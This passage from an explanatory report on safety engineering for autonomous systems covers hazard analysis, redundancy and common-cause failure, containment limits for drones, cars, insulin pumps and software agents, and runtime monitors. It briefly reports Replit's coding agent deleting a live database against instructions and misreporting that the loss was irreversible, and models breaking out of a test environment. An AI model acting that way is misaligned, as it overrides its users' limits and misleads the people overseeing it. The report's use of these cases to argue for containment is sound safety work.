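Both methods depend on what people can imagine. The left-hand side of a bow-tie contains only the causes someone thought of, and the last stage of STPA consists of inventing scenarios. Even listing the losses takes some imagination, since somebody has to realise that an email about a meeting could reveal an illness. The right-hand side of a bow-tie depends less on imagination, because a door that opens by hand helps people escape from a car in water however it got there.

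Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge in their guidance that a team considering what might happen outside the operating domain can analyse only the conditions it can imagine. They suggest using STPA or HAZOP, an older method that *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes as structured brainstorming prompted by guide words. One of their examples is a drone that a storm blows out to sea. If its designers imagined trouble only over land, they may have programmed it to land immediately, which would put it in the water.

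They also make the search more systematic. For each decision, the team lists in a table whether an object is really there, whether the system registers it, and every option open to the system, then works out what happens in each combination. If a robot fails to register an object and keeps going, it hits the object. If a car approaching a roundabout registers a cyclist who isn't there, it stops and another car may run into the back of it. The team doesn't have to explain how the error arose, so the same entry covers glare, a broken sensor and a badly trained classifier. But the table only covers the objects and options the team thought to include.

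All this takes a lot of skilled work. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes cost, more than doubt about STPA's value, as the main obstacle to its wider use, and tests a tool that uses a language model for part of the analysis. The paper also applies STPA to the tool itself and finds hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis and a report emailed with unresolved errors. A language model may well suggest scenarios that a tired team has missed, but if a similar model controls the system under analysis, the two could have the same blind spots.

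### Which safeguards to prefer

The analysis will miss things, so it makes sense to prefer barriers that depend on it as little as possible. *Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) collects 24 principles from the engineering literature and sorts them into four groups: inherently safe design, safety reserves, "safe fail" and procedural safeguards. Listed in this order, they range roughly from measures that don't require anything to function at the critical moment to measures that require a person to do the right thing.

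Official rules follow a similar order. ISO 12100 puts safe design first, protective devices second and warnings third. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which takes effect on 20 January 2027 according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, reserves warnings for risks that remain after the other measures. In chemical engineering, the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) lists inherent safeguards first, then passive, active and procedural ones.

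The best option is to remove the hazard. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, gives the example of using fireproof materials instead of keeping flammable ones cool. The usual objection for autonomous systems is that this makes them less useful. According to *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, inherent limits "very often" restrict such systems too much. For example, a hospital robot that can't open doors can't hurt anyone by opening one, but it can't make deliveries either. Removing one hazard can also increase another. A robot half the weight may carry half the load, and so make twice as many trips past patients.

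The next safeguard is a safety margin, such as the spare strength in a bridge. Hansson says it guards against heavier loads or weaker materials than expected, imperfect theory, unknown ways of failing and human error. Nobody can put good probabilities on the last three, so a margin is one of the few defences against them. It works for an autonomous system wherever the danger depends on something measurable. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit. A margin doesn't work for recognising objects, because a list of object types isn't a quantity that a designer can add a margin to.

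A system that fails should fail into a harmless state. Hansson's examples are the valve that releases steam from an overheated boiler and the dead man's handle that stops a train when the driver falls asleep. Stopping works for trains because signals protect a stationary train from the one behind. But a drone that shuts down in mid-air will fall, and an insulin pump that switches itself off may slowly harm the patient.

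A protective device can also act when it shouldn't. In *Risk Structures*, Gleirscher (2019) analyses an airbag, which can fail to inflate in a crash or inflate when there is no crash. The second failure is worse when a person is driving, because it distracts the driver as well as hitting them. The Machinery Regulation requires guards and protective devices to create no additional hazard. This is demanding for autonomous systems, because an unnecessary stop can itself be a hazard.

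Procedures come last because they rely on people, and an autonomous system may have nobody nearby who knows them, for example when the only people around are pedestrians. Even trained or warned users drift from instructions. In May 2016 Joshua Brown died in Florida when his Tesla, driving on Autopilot, hit a lorry crossing the road. Tesla had told drivers to stay engaged, but according to Dobbe's account of the official investigation, the car's design let them disengage for long periods and use the system in ways that went against that guidance.

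The order is a sensible default, but the measures also combine well. Suppose the hospital robot has gearing that limits it to walking pace (an inherent limit) and a sensor that slows it further when someone is near (a protective function). The robot loses little time in an empty corridor, and if the sensor misses a patient, the gearing still keeps the collision to walking pace.

### What a second layer is worth

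Once engineers estimate how often each barrier in a bow-tie diagram fails, they can calculate how much the barriers reduce risk. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) connects barrier integrity to risk reduction in roughly this way. Suppose a robot has two separate emergency-stop channels, each of which fails 1 time in 100. If they fail independently, the chance of both failing is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

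In practice, some events disable both channels at once. Engineers call this common-cause failure, and they often describe it with a number called the beta factor (β), which is the share of a channel's failures that come from a shared cause. If p is the chance that one channel fails, then:

chance that both fail = βp + ((1 − β)p)²

The first term is the chance of a shared failure, and the second is the chance that both channels fail separately. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the shared part is 0.0005 and the separate part is about 0.00009. The total is about 5.9 in 10,000, roughly six times the figure for independent channels. Shared causes produce one in 20 of each channel's failures, but about 85 per cent of the cases in which both channels fail.

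The same formula shows what the designer should do about it. (For three channels, the bracket is cubed, and the model assumes that a shared cause disables all three.)

| Arrangement | Times that every channel fails, per 10,000 emergencies |
|---|---|
| One channel | 100 |
| Two channels, 15 per cent of failures shared | 15.7 |
| Two channels, 5 per cent shared | 5.9 |
| Three channels, 5 per cent shared | 5.0 |
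| Two channels, 1 per cent shared | 2.0 |
| Two independent channels | 1 |

Making the two existing channels more different from each other cuts the figure by about two-thirds, while adding a third channel of the same kind barely reduces it.

Five per cent may also be too low. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations and proposed beta factors of 11 to 20 per cent for equipment such as shutdown valves and gas detectors. The industry's 2013 handbook had used 5 to 7 per cent. With the new figures, two channels would fail together 12 to 21 times as often as independent ones. The results varied a lot between installations, and valves on an oil platform are a poor guide to sensors on a car. But the results show that engineers who knew their equipment well had underestimated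 shared failures by a factor of two to four.

Two channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose that one emergency in ten happens in heavy rain, that each channel fails one time in ten in the rain, and that neither ever fails in dry weather. Each channel then fails 1 time in 100 overall, as before. Both fail in 1 of every 100 rainy emergencies, which is 1 in 1,000 of all emergencies. A developer who tests each channel separately and multiplies the average failure rates will get 1 in 10,000, which is ten times too low.

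### Keeping the layers separate

For every pair of safeguards, the useful question is what single event could disable both. Hawkins and colleagues expect developers to look for such events at every level of the design. The search leads to a few rules:

- Use sensors that work on different principles. Low sun can blind two cameras at once, but it doesn't affect a switch in the bumper. For the office robot that may not detect translucent walls, Hawkins and colleagues propose an additional sensor of a different type, since a second copy of the first would miss the same wall.
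- Give each channel its own power. Better still, use a brake that a spring applies when the power fails.
- Use different software and different data. A monitor that gets its speed reading from the main computer will repeat the main computer's mistake. This matters especially for a backup controller.
- Have different people design and maintain the channels. Hauge and colleagues include maintenance routines and staff training among the causes of shared failure, and one technician can miscalibrate two sensors in the same afternoon.

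The last rule helps less than one might expect. Littlewood and Strigini describe experiments in which programs written by separate teams for the same task did not fail independently. If both teams receive the same faulty specification, both will probably follow it. One remedy is to give the second team a different and simpler job. For example, the first team's software might plan a route around people, while the second team's only has to stop the robot when something touches it.

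Complete separation is impossible. Both channels in a car act through the same four tyres on the same icy road, and every car in a fleet may run the same software. Norwegian petroleum regulations require "sufficient independence" between barriers rather than complete separation. A list of everything the channels share is more useful for deciding what is sufficient than a single estimate of β.

### The dispute over redundancy

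Some researchers doubt that adding safeguards makes dangerous systems safer. The best known is the sociologist Charles Perrow, author of *Normal Accidents* (1984). *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) summarises his theory that accidents are inevitable in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled, so that trouble in one part quickly reaches others. An extra safeguard adds more parts and interactions. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, two pressure gauges gave conflicting readings, and the second gauge made the operators more confused.

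Researchers in high reliability theory have studied organisations that run dangerous operations for long periods without a major accident. They count redundancy among the features these organisations share.

The political scientist Scott Sagan applied the sceptical view to nuclear security. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Sagan argued that more guards could mean less security because one error can defeat all of them, each may leave the work to the others, and the people in charge may feel protected and so take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security force as it grew and found support for two of these three reasons, including the first. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied to Sagan that such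 arguments only show that the number of guards needs careful thought, not that extra guards would bring no substantial benefit.

For machines, the formula above supports Bunn. In it, shared failures reduce the benefit of another channel but never make it negative. If redundancy makes a system less safe, the cause must be something the formula leaves out.

Adding a second channel can increase false alarms. If each of two channels stops the robot needlessly once in 1,000 hours, and either can stop it alone, the robot will stop needlessly about twice in 1,000 hours. Requiring both channels to agree would nearly eliminate needless stops if the false alarms are independent, but the robot would then fail to stop whenever either channel failed. That would happen about 2 times in 100, twice as often as with one channel.

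The people who write a system's software may take less care if they know it has a backup. Hansson notes that drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later. Similarly, a company that adds an emergency braking unit may start sending its cars onto harder roads. That can be a reasonable use of the unit, but the company can't then also claim the full reduction in risk that the unit would have given on the old roads.

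A safeguard can also hide the fault it protects against. The Therac-20's interlocks hid its editing bug, and nobody understood the bug's importance until people had died on the later Therac-25. Developers can largely avoid this by recording every time a safeguard acts and finding out why.

Time explains part of the disagreement between Perrow's followers and the reliability theorists. Williams and Yampolskiy describe how Shrivastava and colleagues tried to reconcile the two views. An accident may be inevitable in the long run but unlikely within the system's working life. A good safety record also breeds complacency, and staff gradually drift from the written procedures until the barriers are weaker than documented. Redundancy could therefore work well for years and then fail, unless someone keeps checking each layer.

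Hansson's argument for extra layers doesn't depend on the estimated probabilities being right. The *Titanic*'s hull had sixteen watertight compartments, and because people believed she was unsinkable, she carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson imagines a modern shipbuilder who calculates that lifeboats on a new ship would cost over $1 billion per life saved. He thinks a good engineer should fit them anyway, because the calculations may be wrong. Suppose they put the chance of sinking at one in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that they contain a mistake and the true figure is 1 in 100. The overall chance is then about 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possible mistake.

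On its own, this argument would justify any number of barriers, since every calculation might be wrong. It is most convincing for a barrier that would still work if the original calculation were mistaken. Lifeboats would, but a seventeenth watertight compartment would depend on the same assumptions about the hull as the other sixteen.

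## Limiting where the system can go and what it can do

Containment helps even when an autonomous system makes bad decisions, because a well-made limit on its movement, energy or permissions holds no matter what the system decides.

For the limit to work, something other than the decision-making software has to enforce it. If the program that plans a drone's route also checks that the route stays inside the permitted area, an error in its estimate of the drone's position will spoil both the plan and the check. A separate device can cut the motors at the boundary regardless of why the drone got there.

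### A kill switch that didn't work

On 4 July 2019, a pilot on the ground lost control of a 95 kg electric drone during a display at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England. A colleague operated the kill switch, but it had no effect. The drone climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick. When its battery ran down, it fell into a field 40 metres from occupied houses. Nobody was hurt. AAIB's *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, explains how little there was to stop the drone.

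The kill switch looked independent because it had its own battery and radio frequency. It worked by opening a relay that supplied power to the flight controller. The operator had wired the relay to stay closed if the kill switch failed, so that a faulty switch wouldn't bring down a healthy drone, but this also meant that a failed switch left the drone flying. The switch's radio link was one-way, so the crew couldn't tell that they had lost the connection until they tried to use it. They had tested the range of the flight controls around the airfield, but not that of the kill switch.

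The drone had no satellite positioning, so it couldn't detect that it had left its area. It was designed to level itself and hold its last throttle setting if it lost the control signal, and that setting happened to make it climb.

In the end the battery limited the drone's flight, since it could power the drone for 8 minutes at most. The AAIB lists a similar event in Latvia in May 2020, when a 25 kg experimental aircraft flew off with enough fuel for 90 hours at about 70 km/h, or about 6,300 km. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga airport, and the aircraft was found in a tree 13 days after the last reliable information about its position. Loading only the fuel a flight needs is a crude form of containment, but no software error can override it.

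### Geofences and flight termination

A geofence is a boundary defined by map coordinates. The drone's software compares the drone's position with the boundary and makes it turn back, hover or land when it gets too close. This protects against ordinary mistakes, such as a badly planned route, but usually relies on the flight controller to carry out the maneuver.

A flight termination system deliberately ends a drone's flight when the flight controller no longer works properly. It typically cuts power to the motors, so that the drone crashes on ground that the operator has kept clear. *Means of Compliance with Special Condition SC Light UAS Medium Risk 01* (2022), from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), sets out how to keep the termination system separate from the flight controller. A system that a person triggers from the ground needs its own receiver and frequency band, and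 one that triggers automatically needs its own source of position data. The termination system and the flight controller may share a power supply, because a drone that loses all power comes down roughly where it is.

EASA's estimate of the benefit goes like this for a fairly low-risk operation:

- The drone goes out of control less than once in 100 flight hours.
- At most one in ten of those events takes it out of its permitted volume, so that happens less than once in 1,000 hours.
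- The termination system fails less than 1 time in 100.
- The drone therefore escapes the buffer around its volume less than once in 100,000 hours.

The last step is valid only if the termination system and the flight controls fail independently, and it also depends on how long a broken termination system goes unnoticed. EASA states the system's failure rate per flight hour, but the calculation requires the probability that the system is already broken when the crew needs it. If it breaks silently once in 100 flight hours and the crew checks it every five, it will be broken about 2.5 per cent of the time, and the drone could escape two and a half times as often as calculated. EASA requires a check before the first flight of the day and a way for the pilot to tell when the system is unavailable. The Goodwood crew tested their switch before take-off but had no such warning afterwards.

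### Containment levels in SORA

How strong the containment should be depends on what lies beyond the boundary. Aviation authorities in many countries assess this with the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method from JARUS, an international group of such authorities. The current version is JARUS's *SORA Main Body 2.5* (2024), and the EU adopted it in EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025). It divides the surroundings into nested zones:

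- **Flight geography:** where the drone flies in normal operation.
- **Contingency volume:** a margin around it, in which something has gone wrong but the drone can still turn back or land safely. These two zones together make up the operational volume.
- **Ground risk buffer:** a strip of ground on which the drone must come down if it leaves the operational volume.
- **Adjacent ground area:** the land beyond, where the drone might crash if every limit failed. It extends as far as the drone can fly in three minutes at top speed, with a minimum of 5 km and a maximum of 35 km.

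SORA then sets one of three levels of containment:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the operational volume | Less than once in 1,000 flight hours, or no single failure that is likely in the drone's lifetime can cause it | Same as low | Less than once in 10,000 flight hours, or not even an unlikely single failure can cause it |
| Response on leaving | End the flight immediately | Same | Same |
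| Width of the buffer | Normally at least the maximum height of the operational volume | Must also allow for wind, delays and likely failures | Same as medium |
| Leaving the buffer | No separate requirement | No single failure can cause it, and critical software follows a recognised standard | Same as medium |
| Evidence | A declaration | Tests, analysis or similar evidence | EASA verifies the design |

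EASA doesn't count a design or programming error as a "failure", so a drone could satisfy the single-failure rule and still fly out of its permitted area because of a bug. The software requirement partly addresses such errors at the medium and high levels. At the low level, the main protection against them is the termination procedure.

The required level also depends on how much confidence the operator has shown that the drone will stay under control, which SORA grades from I to VI. A drone up to 1 metre across, with an outdoor concert for 100,000 people less than a kilometre away, needs medium containment at grades I and II but only low containment at grade III. This makes sense if the grade is right, because a drone that rarely goes out of control rarely needs its containment. But if the assessors were too optimistic about the drone, they will also have required too little containment,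 so a developer who wants protection against assessment errors has a reason to exceed the minimum.

A tether avoids many of these difficulties. EASA requires the line to be short enough to keep the drone inside its volume, strong enough for 1.5 times the worst expected load, and protected from the propellers. The line still needs inspection, but it doesn't depend on a position signal or a working computer. An operator whose drone inspects one roof or films from one spot seems to have little reason to choose anything more complicated.

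### How wide the buffer has to be

EASA's 2022 method adds two distances: how far the drone flies before the cut-off takes effect, and how far it travels while falling. If v is its speed over the ground, t the delay, h the height and g the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²), then, ignoring air resistance:

buffer = v × t + v × √(2h/g)

Take a drone flying at 20 m/s and a height of 100 m, with a delay of 2 seconds. It covers 40 m before the motors stop. It then falls for about 4.5 seconds and travels another 90 m, so it needs about 130 m. Wind and old position data both increase this:

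| Conditions | Before cut-off | While falling | Buffer needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still air, 2-second delay | 40 m | 90 m | 130 m |
| Position data 1 second late | 60 m | 90 m | 150 m |
| 10 m/s tailwind | 60 m | 135 m | 195 m |
| Both | 90 m | 135 m | 225 m |

The tailwind matters more because it raises the drone's ground speed to 30 m/s throughout the delay and the fall. Air resistance slows the drone's forward motion, so these figures are somewhat too high for still air. Wind also carries the falling drone along. A parachute softens the impact but greatly increases the drift. A drone descending at 5 m/s from a height of 100 m in a 10 m/s wind drifts 200 m.

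The simple rule for low containment, a buffer as wide as the maximum height, would give this drone only about 100 m. That covers the distance it travels while falling, but not the extra distance it travels during the delay. At 20 m/s, the buffer is too short even for the fall if the maximum height is below about 82 m. From 30 m up, for example, the drone travels about 49 m horizontally as it falls, but the buffer would be only 30 m. EASA lets authorities demand a fuller calculation where the rule is unsuitable, and they probably should for any drone that flies fast and low.

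The Goodwood organisers made a similar mistake. They calculated that the drone would travel 22 m after a cut-off, assuming a height of 20 m and a speed of 11 m/s, and allowed no time for anyone to react. During the display it reached 25 m/s, at which speed it would have travelled 50 m after an instant cut-off and about 75 m after a one-second delay. The safety zone was 45 m wide, and the spectators' viewing platform stood 30 m beyond it. If the drone had left its display area at full speed towards the platform, a one-second delay could have brought it down on the spectators. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which had approved the flight, now asks applicants to explain how they calculated the buffer, in guidance titled *Operational volume ground risk buffer and adjacent area*.

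The size of the buffer also depends on what the termination system does to the aircraft. In EASA's 2025 examples, a fixed-wing drone that loses only engine power at a height of about 150 m can glide for almost 3 km. If the system also locks the control surfaces so that the drone can't glide, the buffer shrinks to about 151 m.

The contingency volume takes up additional space. EASA's default allowances are 3 m for satellite positioning error, 3 m for imprecise flying, 1 m for map error and one second for a person to react, plus the distance the drone needs to stop. For a multirotor at 20 m/s, these total about 47 m. Adding the 130 m buffer means the drone must stay about 178 m inside the edge of the land its operator controls. On a square site 500 m across, that leaves a square about 145 m across for normal flying, or 8 per cent of the site. Halving the speed to 10 m/s reduces the total margin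 to about 87 m and leaves 42 per cent of the site, so an operator short of room would do better to fly slowly than to dispute the size of the buffer.

Default allowances can also be too small. The Goodwood team drew their display area on a satellite image from 2015, using the edge of the runway as a reference. The aerodrome had since moved that edge by 15 m, which is 15 times EASA's allowance for map error. Luckily, the change made the area smaller.

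### Speed and area limits on the ground

A drone's operator can clear the ground below and let the aircraft fall, but a car that cut its engine at the edge of its permitted area would stop in traffic. The car has to begin stopping early and in a suitable place, which makes speed limits especially valuable for road vehicles.

ISO 22737, an international standard for slow automated vehicles, combines both kinds of limit by keeping the vehicles on predefined routes and at no more than 32 km/h. With the braking assumed earlier for a car, 8 metres per second squared, a vehicle at that speed stops in about 5 m, compared with 12 m at 50 km/h. If it doesn't brake at all, it hits with about 41 per cent of the energy it would have at 50 km/h.

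A speed cap doesn't require the vehicle to recognise anything, as long as the part that enforces it is separate from the driving software. A limiter in the motor controller, for example, can read wheel speed directly. If the cap is only a rule in the driving software never to request more than 32 km/h, a bug in that software could remove it.

Area limits are weaker on roads, because a street on the approved map can flood or close overnight, as happened with Waymo's cars in San Antonio. Physical barriers help where there is room for them. In a warehouse, a wall between robots and people works regardless of the robots' maps. But people eventually have to go through the door in the wall, so the door needs a switch that stops the robots, and the protection again depends on a device, the switch, working.

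### Dose limits in insulin delivery

The reasoning behind geographic boundaries also applies to the insulin that automated delivery systems give. A sensor measures glucose under the skin every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the person needs, and a pump delivers it. If the sensor reads too high, the system may deliver too much insulin and cause a dangerous fall in blood glucose.

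OpenAPS, an open-source system that people with diabetes developed for themselves, limits the insulin rate in several ways. By default, the program can't set a rate above three times the highest scheduled rate of the day or four times the current scheduled rate. The pump also has a maximum rate, which holds even if the program sends a higher one. The program usually sets each new rate for only 30 minutes, so if it crashes or loses contact with the pump, the pump returns to the person's normal schedule when that time runs out.

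Suppose someone normally needs 1 unit of insulin an hour, and each extra unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL (2.8 mmol/L). A faulty sensor could cause the program to raise the rate to 3 units an hour. After half an hour the person has received one extra unit, but after three hours they have received six, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL if nothing counteracts it. A cap on the rate therefore doesn't protect someone who is asleep while the error continues.

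OpenAPS also caps the amount of extra insulin still active in the body. If that cap is 2 units, glucose can fall by roughly another 100 mg/dL after the system stops delivering extra insulin, because the insulin already delivered keeps working, much as the drone falls after its motors stop. That drop is tolerable for someone at 250 mg/dL but could be fatal for someone at 120.

A tighter cap isn't always safer. Too little insulin leaves glucose high after meals, and stopping delivery for many hours can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acids in the blood. People also get tired of high readings and raise the cap. The right limit differs from person to person, and one that protects an adult may be far too high for a small child.

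### Software that trades, deletes and spends

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had copied new trading software to only seven of eight servers. The new software reused a signal that, on the eighth server, switched on a function Knight had abandoned in 2003. That function did not register when customer orders had been filled, so it kept sending more orders and made about 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

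Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but no automatic control enforced it, so staff had to watch a screen and intervene. The firm ended up with positions worth about $6.65 billion, counting shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning them. At the average pace of that buildup, the account would have passed $2 million in about a second. A final check before orders reached the market could have blocked them without anyone knowing the cause. Staff trying to find the cause made things worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it was working.

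AI agents that write code, send emails or buy things need similar controls. The basic rule, which security engineers call least privilege, is to give each program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises sales figures needs to read the sales database but not to change it. Limits on spending and on the number of actions per hour restrict how an agent uses the permissions it does need. As with the drone, the maximum harm is a rate multiplied by a delay, so an agent that can spend $100 an hour and is checked by a person every eight hours can waste at most $800 between checks.

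In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that the investor Jason Lemkin was building. By Lemkin's account, the database held records on more than 1,200 executives, and he had told the agent to make no changes without his approval. That instruction relied on the agent's compliance, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data, so the instruction was not containment. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of test databases from live ones.

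The agent also reported that the deletion was irreversible, but Lemkin recovered the data. A person deciding how to recover from an agent's mistake shouldn't rely on that agent's account of what is possible.

Wherever possible, an agent's actions should be reversible. A "delete" command can move files to a store that the agent has no permission to empty, and a payment can wait an hour before it goes out. An email can't be recalled once someone has read it, so it needs to be checked before it is sent. Backups need separate credentials, and somebody has to practise restoring them. When an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database by mistake in January 2017, the company found that none of its five backup and replication methods was working reliably.

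The boundary also needs testing. In September 2026, Anthropic described cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into real outside systems because a supposedly closed test environment was connected to the internet. Testers can easily check for such a connection by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment before the test begins.

### How limits stop working

Limits are often too wide from the start, because wider limits cause fewer interruptions and nobody notices the added risk until something goes wrong. A useful check is to ask how much harm the system could do without crossing any of its limits. EASA addresses one form of this problem in its drone rules, telling operators not to extend the operational volume into areas they don't intend to use just to change which land counts as adjacent.

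Sometimes there are good reasons to widen a limit. The UN regulation for cars that keep themselves in lane on motorways originally capped their speed at 60 km/h, but has permitted up to 130 km/h since January 2023. A car at 130 km/h has about 4.7 times the energy and braking distance it has at 60 km/h, so a good record at 60 km/h gives only limited support for the new limit.

A geofence is also weaker if it shares a position sensor with the system it contains. If interference shifts a drone's apparent position by 200 m, the flight controller may steer it out of its area while the geofence still registers it as inside. EASA's 2022 rules require separate position sources for automatic termination but allow both to use the same technology, because EASA considers a stricter requirement disproportionate to the limited reliability it expects of these systems. Having two satellite receivers protects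 against one of them breaking, but jamming or a false signal can affect both. A draft European standard on ending drone flights, part of the *Aerospace series*, calls for independence from other aircraft systems to reduce such shared failures, but doesn't cover IT security. Developers worried about deliberate interference would need a limit that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a timer, a small battery or a tether.

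Exceptions also build up. A warehouse robot gets access to one more aisle, or an agent gets a password for an urgent job and keeps it. Each change may be reasonable, but whoever approves it usually considers it alone. If each of 20 exceptions has a 1 per cent chance of opening a path to harm, the chance that at least one does is about 18 per cent, assuming they are independent. Some exceptions are more dangerous in combination. Permission to read private files and permission to send emails are each fairly safe alone, but an agent with both can leak the files.

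Copying old exceptions is risky too. The Goodwood drone flew under an exemption from the normal rules, and the CAA had adapted the exemption's wording from earlier ones. Read literally, its speed limits might have applied only when the drone was within 30 m of people or buildings, and the AAIB had to ask the CAA what it meant. The exemption did at least expire after five days. With an expiry date, the system returns to the tighter limit unless somebody justifies the exception again.

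## Detecting trouble and switching to a simpler controller

Limits on speed, place and permissions still leave a system room to do harm. A hospital robot that can't exceed walking pace can still bump into one patient after another, and a self-driving taxi confined to approved streets can still drive into a flood on one of them. A runtime monitor adds a further safeguard by checking the system as it operates. If the monitor detects trouble, a backup controller takes over from the main one. The monitor has to detect trouble early enough for the backup to deal with it, and the backup has to work in the conditions that made the main controller fail.

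### Recognising the edge of the operating domain

One kind of trouble is leaving the operating domain. This can be hard to detect, because designers may define the domain in terms that no sensor measures. Hawkins and colleagues assume in their guidance that detection will never be perfect, and they require developers to document the approximations they use.

One approximation is a stand-in measurement. In their example, a car's domain includes a maximum intensity of rain, and the car already has a rain sensor for its automatic wipers, so the designers treat the wipers' switch to rapid speed as the edge of the domain. This is acceptable because the wipers switch before the rain reaches the maximum, so the car leaves autonomous operation early. Official flood warnings can come too late, as Waymo found in Atlanta, where the flooding came before the advisory. A stand-in also covers only the quantity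 it tracks. Wiper speed depends on the water hitting the windscreen now, not on water that collected in a dip an hour ago.

Some operating domains have awkward boundaries. Hawkins and colleagues describe a system for finding tumours in scans that is valid for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because those were the ages with enough training data. A patient of 55 is outside the domain even though younger and older patients are inside it. A farm robot that may work in rain but not in snow has to decide when sleet becomes snow. A car that can drive itself only on motorways leaves its domain when an accident diverts it onto a minor road, even though nothing in the car has failed.

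They ask developers to check four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and crossing back in. In each one, the system can be wrong about the timing, wrong about the fact, or hold on to its conclusion for too short or too long a time. For a drone with a wind limit, the errors might look like this:

| Error | On the way out | On the way back |
|---|---|---|
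| Timing | It registers the strong wind ten seconds late | It takes off before the wind has dropped |
| Accuracy | A sheltered sensor misses the wind altogether | It mistakes a lull between gusts for calm |
| Persistence | One low reading cancels the alarm | It stays grounded for hours in still air |

A margin helps when a system recognizes trouble late. The drone mentioned earlier can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h but treats 12 km/h as its limit. Suppose it averages its readings over 10 seconds to smooth out noise, and the wind is rising by 0.5 km/h every second. The average then lags the true wind by about 2.5 km/h, which uses up most of the 3 km/h margin before the drone starts to respond.

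Persistence errors matter most when conditions fluctuate around the limit. If the wind varies between 11 and 13 km/h, a drone with a single threshold could change mode every few seconds. Hawkins and colleagues suggest keeping the system in its "outside" status for a minimum period. A designer can also set two thresholds, so that the drone stops at 12 km/h but resumes only after the wind has stayed below 9 km/h for ten minutes. Engineers call this hysteresis. The drone loses some flying time but avoids repeated transitions, each of which could go wrong.

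Tests can only sample a complicated boundary, so Hawkins and colleagues expect simulation and analysis as well. They also list two transitions that should never happen, both of which start autonomous operation outside the domain. A check before starting is probably the easiest to get right, since a parked machine has time to take several readings and usually does no harm by staying where it is.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

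Boundary checks work only for conditions that somebody thought to include. For the rest, developers can add a detector that estimates how closely an input, such as a camera image, resembles the system's training data. A neural network produces an output for any image, however strange, and Rueß and Burton warn that such networks are usually not robust on inputs they were not trained on.

Some detectors use the network's own confidence, which takes little computation but is unreliable because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong output. Others measure how far the network's internal representation of an image lies from those of the training images, or run several networks and treat disagreement between their outputs as a warning. Each method produces a score, and the developer has to choose the score at which the system reacts.

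That choice is hard because cameras produce so many images. If a camera takes 10 a second and the detector wrongly flags 1 per cent of ordinary ones, there will be 360 false alarms an hour. To reduce that to one in 100 hours, the detector could wrongly flag only one image in 3.6 million, and at such a strict setting it would miss many more of the unfamiliar images. Requiring five flagged images in a row would help much less than it would if the errors were independent, because consecutive images are almost identical and whatever fooled the detector once will probably fool it again. The useful measure of a detector is therefore the share of unfamiliar images it misses at a false-alarm rate acceptable for the machine.

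It is hard to measure how well a detector recognises unfamiliar images, because testers have to supply the images and can supply only the kinds they think of. Unfamiliarity is also an unreliable sign of danger. A lorry with a mural on its side may be new to the network but harmless, while the network may miss a pedestrian in ordinary clothes on an ordinary street. A detector's warning seems more suitable as a reason to slow down and leave more room than as the only trigger for an emergency stop.

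### The Simplex design

A monitor can check where the machine is heading and whether there is still time to prevent harm, without judging whether the main software has understood the scene. This is the idea behind the Simplex architecture. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the architecture to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues and a 2001 paper by Sha, who called it "using simplicity to control complexity". According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for testing new controllers on dangerous equipment and updating controllers while the equipment was running.

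It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The main controller proposes an action. It may be a neural network that nobody can prove safe.
2. The monitor works out where the machine could be by the next check if the action goes ahead.
3. A switching rule compares those positions and speeds with the ones from which the backup controller could still recover.
4. If recovery would still be possible, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup takes control and brings the machine to a fallback state.
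5. Once the machine is safely away from the limit and the main controller's proposals are acceptable again, the monitor may give control back.

The backup can be much less capable than the main controller. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) calls this asymmetry fundamental to the design. A warehouse robot's main controller might plan routes around people, predict where they will walk and choose which shelf to visit first, while its backup only applies the brakes. Engineers can analyse a braking routine far more thoroughly than they could a second route planner.

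The fifth step is easy to get wrong. If the main controller fails to detect a pallet, it drives forward, the backup brakes, the monitor returns control, and the main controller drives forward again. Engineers call this rapid alternation "chattering". Hysteresis helps here too, but it doesn't fix the flaw in the main controller, which will probably make the same mistake until the scene changes. A sensible rule might be to return control automatically once or twice, then wait until a person has found out why the backup keeps taking over.

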